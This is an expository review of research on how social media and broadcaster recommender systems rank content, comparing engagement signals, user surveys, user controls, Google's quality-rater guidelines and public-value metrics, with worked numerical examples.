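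In the survey experiment on toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tried to measure dislike by asking participants how much they would need to be paid to read more posts like the ones they had seen. Participants asked for somewhat more to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence for this was only suggestive. Profanity did not change the amount they asked for, and they found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version. The abstract of the May 2026 revision keeps the finding about curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

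*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's stated values instead of their opinions of single posts. In autumn 2024 the researchers surveyed 715 US X users about 19 basic values, the same set that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to let people re-rank their own feeds. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers could see which of these posts X had promoted to the main feed.

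Rank correlation measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. People's own values had a rank correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and this was the same for both parties. The correlation between people's own values and the values X promoted was −0.150. X tended to promote posts about security, tradition and obeying rules, and to hold back posts about caring and protecting nature.

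| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by X | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Liked by the user | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but some also reply to argue, and because X weights replies heavily, it would then show them more posts to argue with. The researchers did not test this causally, and only about 65 of the 961 engagements they could analyse (6.8%) were replies. In their replication, the correlation for promoted posts was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and still negative for Democrats (−0.199).

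The negative correlation also describes how X selected from posts that already leaned towards the user's values, so the resulting feed could still match those values fairly well overall. Stanford HAI's press article about the research, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the data, this could be true only of replies.

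A small study of news shows more directly how people's actions can conflict with their stated wishes. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they had engaged about equally with reliable and unreliable ones.

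Twenty of them then arranged a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they found their own feeds more satisfying. Kim and colleagues had excluded four people who showed no gap between their clicks and their coins, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. Arranging a feed for somebody else may also bring out people's views on what others should read, which the researchers partly intended.

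### What people would choose instead

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want them, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

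Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People were, in effect, choosing politics they agreed with, including attacks on people they disagreed with. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed made no significant difference to how they felt about either side.

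This may be partly because there were so few tweets to choose from. About half of them came from the engagement-based ranking, and a platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts by political opponents that people would welcome. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

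In the news study, feeds ranked by stated preferences were no more one-sided than those ranked by engagement. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that stated preferences need not create echo chambers, but their participants chose from 15 posts that the researchers had politically balanced. The Twitter result better reflects what a platform would face, because participants judged tweets from their own feeds.

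### Whether it changes political attitudes

Participants in the Twitter audit also reported how each political tweet made them feel about the two sides. The ranked tweets made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. They answered right after reading each tweet, so the feeling may have passed within minutes.

The experiments from the 2020 election project measured attitudes over months. Iyer reports that the chronological-feed experiment found no significant change in affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other). It also found no significant change in knowledge of the news, political participation or polarization over issues. A second experiment removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which cut the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2%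 to 2.5% but had no detectable effect on polarization. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment, which reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

These large, carefully designed experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a different feed would quickly make people less polarized, but their broader implications are less clear. Michael Wagner, the professor the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. He later said that Facebook had publicly announced the emergency changes but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News.

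If those changes made the ranked feed unusually clean, the experiment could have missed an effect of the ordinary ranking. Bagchi and colleagues raise this possibility, but they measured views of news articles, not attitudes. The experiment might also have found no effect for other reasons. Politics was a small part of what people saw on Facebook, three months may be too short, and the participants' friends were still using ranked feeds and sharing what they found there.

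Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, based on an experiment they ran on X without the company's involvement. They paid 4,965 active US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. Because 24% of the participants had previously used the chronological feed, the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

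Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, shifting an index of their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, and a lack of participants can't be the reason, since that part of the experiment had three times as many people.

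The difference may come from the accounts people follow. By the end, 11.7% of those who had just moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who moved the other way kept following the accounts they had already found, so their chronological feed still reflected some of the ranking's influence. Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had likewise used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed it.

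This explanation is plausible, but the people using the chronological feed in 2023 had chosen it. They were also older and better educated than other users, and they used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for these differences and got similar results, but they could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. It also reflects what X promoted that summer, and a different platform could shift opinion in another direction or not at all.

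Neither switch in the X experiment had a detectable effect on affective polarization, which matches the Facebook results. However, rankings designed to reduce it achieved a small reduction in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Leaving a platform may also do more than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment.

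All the feed experiments changed only what their participants read, so politicians, activists and news outlets had little reason to write differently. If engagement-based ranking affects politics mainly by rewarding some kinds of post and discouraging others, both the treated and control groups would have been reading posts shaped by those incentives, and comparing the groups would miss much of the effect.

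## Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preference by asking participants about every tweet in it. No platform could ask users about every post it might show, so companies ask a small sample of users about single posts, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add the prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. Some platforms also let users adjust the ranking directly.

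### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Platforms use item-level surveys, which ask users about one particular post, because engagement is ambiguous. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, explains in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that a click doesn't show what the person thought of the article or video afterwards.

TikTok engineers describe their system in Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), *USM*. One survey asks users whether they liked a video they have just seen. Another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and people who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as that it is hateful or sexually suggestive. The engineers train a model on these answers, along with information about the users and the videos. For any user and any video, the model can then estimate the probability of each answer. TikTok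 adds these estimates to the ranking score:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(answer i) + other terms

The ranking score combines predicted likes, follows and other responses with the predicted chance that a user will answer "I don't like it". That answer needs a negative weight, just as a predicted report does. In an invented example, video A scores 0.50 on the other terms and has a 20% chance of getting that answer, while video B scores 0.46 and has a 5% chance. With a weight of −0.2, A ranks higher, by 0.46 to 0.45. With a weight of −0.5, B ranks higher, by 0.435 to 0.40. The company therefore still decides how much users' stated opinions affect the ranking.

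After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%.

According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Facebook asks some viewers of its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers convert the five-point answers to yes or no, then train a small model to predict them from inputs that include the main system's engagement predictions. This lets Facebook use the survey answers to interpret behaviour. For instance, the model might learn that long viewing is a better sign of interest for cookery videos than for videos of accidents.

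Of the videos that Facebook's older rules identified as matching a viewer's interests, 48.3% did, according to the viewer. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks were still wrong. Even so, in a test on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

### How the wording changes what rises

Many viewers would say that a video explaining how to fill in a tax return was worth their time, but few would want more like it or say that it matched their interests. A platform choosing between that video and one of a comedian would promote the tax video if it ranked by whether viewers found a video worth their time, and the comedian's video if it ranked by either of the other two measures.

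In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three such questions on a large video platform in 18 countries. They asked some users whether a video was worth their time, others how well it matched their interests, and others how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable. For videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself projects, wanting to return correlated more strongly with time well spent (0.69) than with interests (0.55), while for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with time well spent (0.51).

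The answer options matter too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) records what 18 participants from industry and academia agreed on at a day-long workshop. Several participants said that people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it does a poor job of separating good posts from very good ones. YouTube tried to spread the answers out with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

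Participants also found large differences between asking whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. Asking about other people is an old way to avoid answers that respondents might find embarrassing, but it measures what respondents believe about others, and those beliefs can be wrong.

Several platforms have tried different wordings of survey questions to find ones whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. I think this weakens the claim that a ranking based on the answers simply follows users' wishes, because although the answers are real, the company chose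 the question partly because it already knew which posts would score badly.

Ranking by what users say they want can still improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### What platform staff knew in 2024

By the time of the workshop, five of the seven platforms represented were using item-level surveys in this way. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. The same model could work better for some subjects or users than for others, so a platform might need to collect extra answers about, say, politics.

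The participants agreed that engagement-based ranking helps retention, which several platforms had confirmed in tests lasting months or years. On Twitter, users in a test group with a chronological feed, begun in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Staff believed that surveys could increase retention further. Several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, although this depended on the survey's wording and the definition of retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence at the time that surveys increase retention.

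Questions about the platform as a whole were much less useful for ranking. When Facebook moved to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. Broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations in tests of one to six months, so a company needs very large samples to detect a change.

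This limits what item-level surveys can achieve. A platform can learn fairly easily that people approve of each video they watch and still know little about whether they are glad they spent the evening watching videos.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Public evidence on retention has improved since the workshop. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that shows users the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, watch time rose by about half a percent. The rate of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and a measure of retention rose by about 0.04% in both.

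Of the three questions Bakhshi and colleagues compared, the one about returning asks users directly about retention. The researchers first tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. A model using people's recent activity, their reaction to the video and other background information was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding answers about interests or time well spent made no significant difference.

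The answers were especially informative about users with little recorded activity. For these users, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning the next day by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

To use the question in ranking, the engineers trained a model to predict the answers and set two cut-offs. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability p of a positive answer is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p) points, where the engineers choose β. For example, if β is 0.5, a video with a p of 0.18 loses 0.10 points. Videos between the two cut-offs keep their score. The engineers set the lower cut-off so that about 60% of the videos below it would have drawn a negative answer.

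In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra visit a year for someone who opens the app ten times a day. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

The two tests measured different things, so the effect on return visits can't be compared directly with the much larger jump from 78% to 83%. In the first test, the researchers had each person's actual answer, whereas in the second the platform adjusted some of the scores using only a guess at the answer, based largely on behaviour it was already recording.

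The comparison also can't show that this question is the best of the three for users. The researchers judged all three by how well they predicted return visits, which shows which one best serves a company that wants retention. Only this question asks about returning, and a person who can't stop watching might truthfully answer "very likely" and also say that the videos were a waste of time.

In the October 2025 version of their abstract, Bakhshi and colleagues criticised engagement signals for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published abstract mentions only future return, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run value for users.

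### Giving users the weights

Surveys give each user very little say over their own feed, and user controls give them more. TikTok's "Manage Topics" tool, launched in 2024, has sliders for subjects such as sport, travel and current affairs, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*.

The value weights that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave to X users go further. The 19 values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in whose theory some values support one another and others conflict, as caring does with power. The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and each weight w can run from −1 to 1. The post's score is then

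score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the post's score on a value. Posts with equal scores keep the order they had in X's feed.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the rest at zero. The scores for these invented posts are:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours raise money for a sick child | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
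| A colleague thanks her team for a prize | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A photo of lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| An executive boasts of crushing a rival | 0 | 4 | 5 | −3.0 |

The lunch photo scores zero because it expresses none of these values. The rule therefore tends to favour posts with a strong message over small talk, and in the experiments the re-ranked feeds expressed values more strongly overall.

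In the first experiment, the researchers showed 141 X users two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked version in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 90% for caring but 47% for avoiding upsetting other people, the lowest rate among the 19 values.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one. People who could use all 19 sliders did not report significantly more effort, though some complained of having too many options. They tended to promote posts about other people's welfare, whereas X demotes posts about caring, according to Epstein and colleagues.

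These results show that the sliders do roughly what users intend. The experiments did not test whether people would enjoy such a feed for months, and each one re-ranked only posts that X had already selected for that user.

The bigger obstacle is that few people use controls. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users used any control other than following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let users choose to hide the number of likes on their posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

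People use a control more if it is visible and takes one tap. Facebook found this with the small X in the corner of each post, which removes the post from the feed. When Facebook trained a model to predict such negative feedback and used its predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. A control that few people use can therefore improve the feed for everyone else, if the platform uses the feedback in ranking.

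### What happens after "not interested"

TikTok's "Not interested" button is harder to find, since users have to press and hold a video or open the share menu. Some users complain that it doesn't work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the button with automated accounts. The researchers trained an account to like a topic, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts to compare different actions from the same starting point.

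TikTok responds to its "Not interested" button, often strongly. In a test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them got feeds with 30.5% cooking, while accounts that skipped them got 16%. Accounts that watched the videos and then pressed "Not interested" got 4.75%, about the same as an account with no history. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting.

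But the response can be short-lived. After 200 videos, the researchers had some accounts watch videos on the unwanted topic without rejecting them. The topic came back significantly in five of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button, and in 11 for accounts that had only skipped.

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics may return within minutes once users stop pressing the button. In the study, the accounts that stopped pressing it also watched videos on the topic instead of skipping them. If the topic were cooking, TikTok could reasonably conclude that the user had changed their mind. But the same conclusion could harm someone trying to give up gambling, who may have pressed the button to protect themselves from a moment of weakness. A ranking system that lets the latest behaviour override an earlier request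 again puts revealed preferences above stated ones.

If a user watches several videos on a topic they had rejected, the app could simply ask whether they want it back before showing more. The accounts in the study stuck to a single interest more persistently than most people do, so rejected topics could return at quite different rates for real users.

### Missing and flattering answers

Surveys yield very few answers. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the users who see it respond. That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would see about one survey a day and answer about one every 50 days. So when the platform predicts this person's opinion of a new video, it relies mostly on other people's answers.

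The people who answer may also be unusual. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's users are enthusiasts, of whom 10% answer a survey, and 9,000 are casual users, of whom 1% answer. If 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of casual users like what they see, the 190 answers will suggest that 61% of people are satisfied. The true figure is 44%. TikTok corrects for this by estimating each person's probability of answering and weighting the answer by

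1 / P(answers the survey)

In the example, each enthusiast's answer would count 10 times and each casual user's 100 times, which gives the right total. But weighting assumes that casual users who answer think like those who don't. If the most annoyed users ignore every survey, weighting can't recover their opinions.

The timing of the question can exclude opinions too. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no answers from people who swipe away immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by also surveying people about videos they skipped.

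Answers that flatter the respondent are harder to detect than careless ones. People may say they want documentaries because they want to be the sort of person who watches them. Li and colleagues checked their survey by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more than average, and dissatisfied viewers less. This suggests that the answers weren't careless, but it doesn't show whether to trust the survey or engagement when they conflict, which is when a survey adds most. In the slider experiment, the weights people chose generally matched their answers to a values questionnaire, but the same wish to look good could have shaped both, since both are self-descriptions.

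Random surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons. Organised groups can report or block an opponent's posts in large numbers, but they can't choose when a survey will appear.

### Narrow feeds and other people

Asking people about their interests disadvantages topics they haven't discovered yet. Someone who has never seen a video about beekeeping can't easily say that it matches their interests, even if they would have become interested in the subject. Meta says its survey model helps surface niche videos in place of generally popular ones, but still lists more diverse recommendations as future work. The risk is greater with politics, since participants in the Twitter study mostly used their stated preferences to drop the other side's tweets.

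Users may welcome each post in a feed that is too narrow, so asking about single posts will not reveal the problem, but asking about the whole visit can. In 2023, YouTube asked some users what had been wrong with their homepage that day, and one of the options was "Too few videos from new topics/channels".

The most serious limitation of ranking by what users say they want is that this content can harm other people. Viewers may sincerely enjoy a video that humiliates a stranger, or feel satisfied with a false health tip that they then pass on to a relative. In Meta's large test of this approach, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, but violations of the platform's rules fell by only 0.34%.

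Users' ratings can also miss benefits to other people. A resident with no interest in council business would give the post about the library closure a low rating, though the library's users would gain if more residents knew about the plan. Facebook and TikTok try to include such effects by asking users to judge on behalf of others, Facebook with its "good for the world" question and TikTok with its question about suitability. But the platforms ask only people who were shown the post. A person defamed by a popular video has no say unless the video and then the survey happen to appear in their feed.

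## Ranking for quality and public value

Companies that rank for more than engagement often call their aim "quality", but the word covers three different things. Quality in the narrow sense means an item is well made and reliable. User value means the person who saw it is glad they did. Public value means society is better off because people saw it.

A news report can benefit the public in ways that neither clicks nor survey answers record. Suppose a local newspaper publishes an accurate, clearly written report on the council's budget, and an app shows it to 1,000 residents. Twenty open it, and most of them find it dull. But one notices that the council has cut the money for repairing a bridge and complains at the next meeting, and the council restores the money. Everyone who drives over the bridge benefits, including people who scrolled past the report.

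The three can come apart in other ways too:

| Invented item | Quality | User value | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report on the council's budget | High | Low for most people | High |
| A friend's blurred photo of her new baby | Low | High | About zero |
| False story about a rival party, enjoyed by supporters | Low | High | Negative |
| Clear, accurate video on how to steal a car | High | High for a few | Negative |

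A careful reader can judge an item's quality by examining it, and users can report whether they were glad to see it. Public value depends on what many people do later, so nobody can measure it for a single post. Organisations that care about public value have to use substitutes. Google mostly uses quality, and public service broadcasters mostly use the mix of programmes they recommend.

### How Google's raters judge a page

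The most detailed public instructions for judging quality are Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), better known as the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that the 182-page edition of September 2025 is still current. In 2023, Google counted about 16,000 raters who used the guidelines, all working for outside contractors. Google expects the raters to set aside their own politics and religion and represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for.

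A rater typically sees a search query and a result, and gives the result two ratings. One of these, page quality, runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half-steps between, and does not depend on the query. The rater works out what the page is for, then judges how well it achieves that purpose. This includes assessing the effort, originality and skill that went into the page, checking its accuracy if it gives information, and researching what independent sources say about the site. Trust matters most, and Google gives the example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy even if the scammer is a leading expert on scams.

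The other rating, needs met, runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets and depends on what the searcher probably wanted. In one of Google's examples, someone searches for the number of octaves on a guitar and gets a result showing the number for a piano. The linked page is good enough for a quality rating between Medium+ and High, but the result is rated Fails to Meet because Google's rule is that a useless result gets the lowest rating, however good the page is.

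Page quality therefore roughly measures quality, and needs met roughly measures user value, though a rater judges it rather than the searcher. Low page quality can lower the needs-met rating. For example, a page about the symptoms of dehydration by someone with no medical expertise gets a low needs-met rating even though it is on topic, because a searcher can't rely on it. But if someone searches for a particular website by name, that site is rated Fully Meets even if its quality is terrible.

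Google's raters account for public value mainly by applying rules on harm. They must give the Lowest rating to pages that harm individuals, promote hatred of groups such as a religion's followers, or mislead people in harmful ways. This applies to government and university pages too. A page counts as harmful to individuals if it could reasonably be expected to harm the most vulnerable people who might see it. A page counts as promoting hatred only if its tone is serious or mean-spirited, and criticism of a religious doctrine generally does not count. Harmfully misleading pages include those that give false election dates or claim that lemons cure cancer. Google exempts questions without an established answer, such as which healthcare system works better, and warns raters that much one-sided or distasteful content does not deserve the Lowest rating.

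Google also sets higher standards for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could seriously affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. The category clearly includes tsunami evacuation routes but not music awards. It also covers trust in public institutions and information about elections and voting. Google added the wording on elections and voting in the September 2025 edition, which Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* describes as a minor update with revised definitions of these topics.

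The council budget would probably count as such a topic, so a rater should check the report's accuracy more strictly than they would for a page about washing jeans. Although the guidelines penalise pages that harm society, they don't reward pages for benefiting it, so the budget report gets no extra credit for being important. An excellent page about jeans can earn the same rating, because Google tells raters that no helpful purpose makes one page better than another.

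This is less of a problem for search than for a feed. A resident who wants to know about the budget can search for it, and a good search engine will find the report. A feed has no query, so the report will reach people who haven't thought about the budget only if the ranking gives it some weight.

### What the ratings change

Google uses raters' judgments to test changes to its ranking system, since raters could never read the whole web. No single rating can move a page up or down in the results.

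In 2023, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, told a federal court that Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines those scores across a sample of queries into a measure called information satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. Suppose engineers propose giving more weight to sites run by medical experts, and the scores for three sample queries go from 60, 72 and 81 to 66, 72 and 78. If Google took a simple average, the measure would rise from 71 to 72, which favours the change even though one query's score fell. If Google then adopted the change, pages that no rater has seen would also move up or down in the results.

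A real gain of one point would be enormous. Rijo reports Nayak's estimate that losing Wikipedia entirely would cost about half a point.

Raters also compare two sets of results side by side, one with the proposed change and one without. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company ran 124,942 of these comparisons in 2023. It also ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic, usually starting with 0.1% of users, and measured things like clicks and abandoned searches. It launched 4,781 changes that year. Google therefore has evidence about both quality and engagement when it decides on a change, but if the two conflict, a person still has to choose between them.

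Google uses ratings to build its ranking systems as well as to test them. According to a trial exhibit released by the US Department of Justice, Google's engineers produce most ranking signals by fitting a curve to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* covers a 2025 court ruling on a Google ranking model trained partly on raters' scores. A rating of one page can therefore slightly change how Google ranks thousands of similar pages.

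Google's John Mueller wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied in *Google* (2026) that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Publishers can write for the raters' criteria either way, and Google encourages them to do so. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* that in October 2026 Google expanded its advice to website owners to explain how raters judge a page's main content.

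One weakness of these criteria is that reputation takes time to build. Google tells raters that awards and a history of original reporting are strong evidence in a news site's favour, but a new site that covers one town's council may have neither. Raters are then supposed to look harder at its other qualities, though an established newspaper still starts with an advantage.

### Turning a public remit into measures

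Public service broadcasters such as the BBC and Germany's ZDF have legal duties to serve the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) lists universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation among the values they must uphold. Private media companies mainly pursue revenue and market share, and use their recommender systems to increase engagement and time spent.

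Engineers can't put a word like "excellence" into a ranking formula, so broadcasters look for things they can count. Grün (2023), in a presentation on ZDF's recommender systems, lists four public value metrics alongside the usual clicks and viewing volume. In their common definitions, they are:

- diversity: how different the recommended programmes are from one another
- coverage: how much of the catalogue the system recommends to anyone
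- novelty: how far it goes beyond programmes that are already popular or familiar
- serendipity: how often it recommends something unexpected that the viewer turns out to like

A simple measure of diversity is the share of pairs in a list that belong to different genres:

diversity = pairs from different genres / all pairs

A list with three crime dramas, a documentary and a news programme contains ten pairs. Three of them pair one crime drama with another and the other seven mix genres, so the list scores 0.7. A list of five crime dramas would score 0.

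The result depends heavily on how the broadcaster defines the categories. A list with a crime drama, a quiz, a comedy, a soap opera and a talent show scores 1, the maximum, if the categories are genres, but 0 if they are information, education, culture and entertainment, because every programme is entertainment. ZDF committed itself to those four categories in 2019. According to *Public service online offerings and internet-specific design tools*, an analysis from the Bavarian research institute bidt, ZDF's plan for its online services requires personalisation to respect a balance between them.

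Coverage also doesn't measure what an audience sees in common. A system that shows half the audience only news and the other half only drama covers both kinds of programme, but the two halves share nothing. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* therefore pairs diversity with commonality, roughly how far a whole audience encounters the same kinds of culture. Commonality is closer than coverage to what a broadcaster achieved by showing everyone the same evening schedule. Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025), in *Public service algorithms*, likewise name universality as one of the principles that become harder to fulfil as broadcasters move to video on demand.

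All these metrics measure what a system recommends, and sometimes what people watch, but not whether viewers understand the budget better or are more likely to vote. A broadcaster could raise its diversity score by recommending documentaries that nobody watches.

### A score term, a constraint or a fixed slot

A broadcaster can build public value into a recommender in three main ways. As an example with invented numbers, suppose its app has three places on the front page and five programmes to choose from. Editors have given each programme a public value score V from 0 to 1, and the system has predicted how likely one viewer is to watch it.

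| Programme | Category | P(watch) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime drama | Entertainment | 0.30 | 0 |
| Quiz show | Entertainment | 0.24 | 0 |
| Talent show | Entertainment | 0.21 | 0 |
| History documentary | Education | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Report on council budgets | Information | 0.08 | 1 |

If the system ranks only by predicted viewing, the three entertainment programmes win.

**A term in the score.** The broadcaster adds public value to the formula with its own weight, λ:

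score = P(watch) + λ × V

With the weight λ at 0.15, the highest public value counts as much as 15 percentage points of predicted viewing. The budget report then scores 0.23 and replaces the talent show. With λ at 0.10, the report scores only 0.18 and the talent show stays. With λ at 0.20, the budget report and the history documentary replace the talent show and the quiz show.

The BBC describes a version of this method in a blog post about its work with editors. Its engineers build mathematical measures of novelty and diversity into what the system optimises. Diversity depends on the rest of the list, so the system can't give each programme a fixed V. It can instead fill one place at a time and lower a programme's score if it resembles those already chosen. X's ranking uses a similar step to add variety, so the same mathematics can serve a commercial goal.

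The broadcaster can set a **constraint**, such as "at least one of the three places must go to information or education", and the system then finds the most watchable list that meets it. Here it would choose the crime drama, the quiz show and the history documentary. The documentary and the budget report both meet the rule, but this viewer is more likely to watch the documentary. If the rule required a programme from the information category, the budget report would be included.

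A constraint guarantees every viewer something from the required category, whereas a score term does not. If another viewer had a 0.40 chance of watching each of the entertainment programmes, a λ of 0.15 would show that viewer only entertainment. However, a constraint applies even on days when every programme in the required category is poor.

With a **fixed slot**, an editor puts the budget report in second place for everyone, and the system fills the other two places with the crime drama and the quiz show. This works well for breaking news, since an editor can act before the system has any data on who is watching. It also gives the audience something in common. But the editor can't adapt the slot to people who watched the report yesterday or who live in another region.

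Many news organisations combine editors' choices with automated ones. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) calls this mix "controlled personalization" and describes it as typical of traditional news outlets. Social platforms could also reserve space for news, an approach related to the "Add News" experiment.

The table below gives the expected number of programmes watched per visit under each rule, assuming that the predictions are right and that a programme's position doesn't affect whether people watch it.

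| Rule | Programmes shown | Expected number watched |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing only | Crime, quiz, talent | 0.75 |
| Score term, λ = 0.15 | Crime, quiz, budget | 0.62 |
| Score term, λ = 0.20 | Crime, budget, history | 0.53 |
| At least one from information or education | Crime, quiz, history | 0.69 |
| Budget report in a fixed slot | Crime, budget, quiz | 0.62 |

The loss of viewing ranges from 8% with the broad constraint to 29% with the larger weight. The loss is small with the broad constraint only because it leaves out the budget report, so a broadcaster needs to know which programme it is giving up viewing to promote.

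### The cost in real viewing

These losses follow from the assumption that the predictions are right. Real predictions are often wrong, which leaves room to improve viewing and public value together.

*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared several recommendation methods on the video service of the German public broadcaster ARD. Past viewing data suggested that a modern neural network would make the most accurate predictions. In a live A/B test, however, a much simpler method that recommends programmes similar to those a person has watched did best on both engagement and public value metrics.

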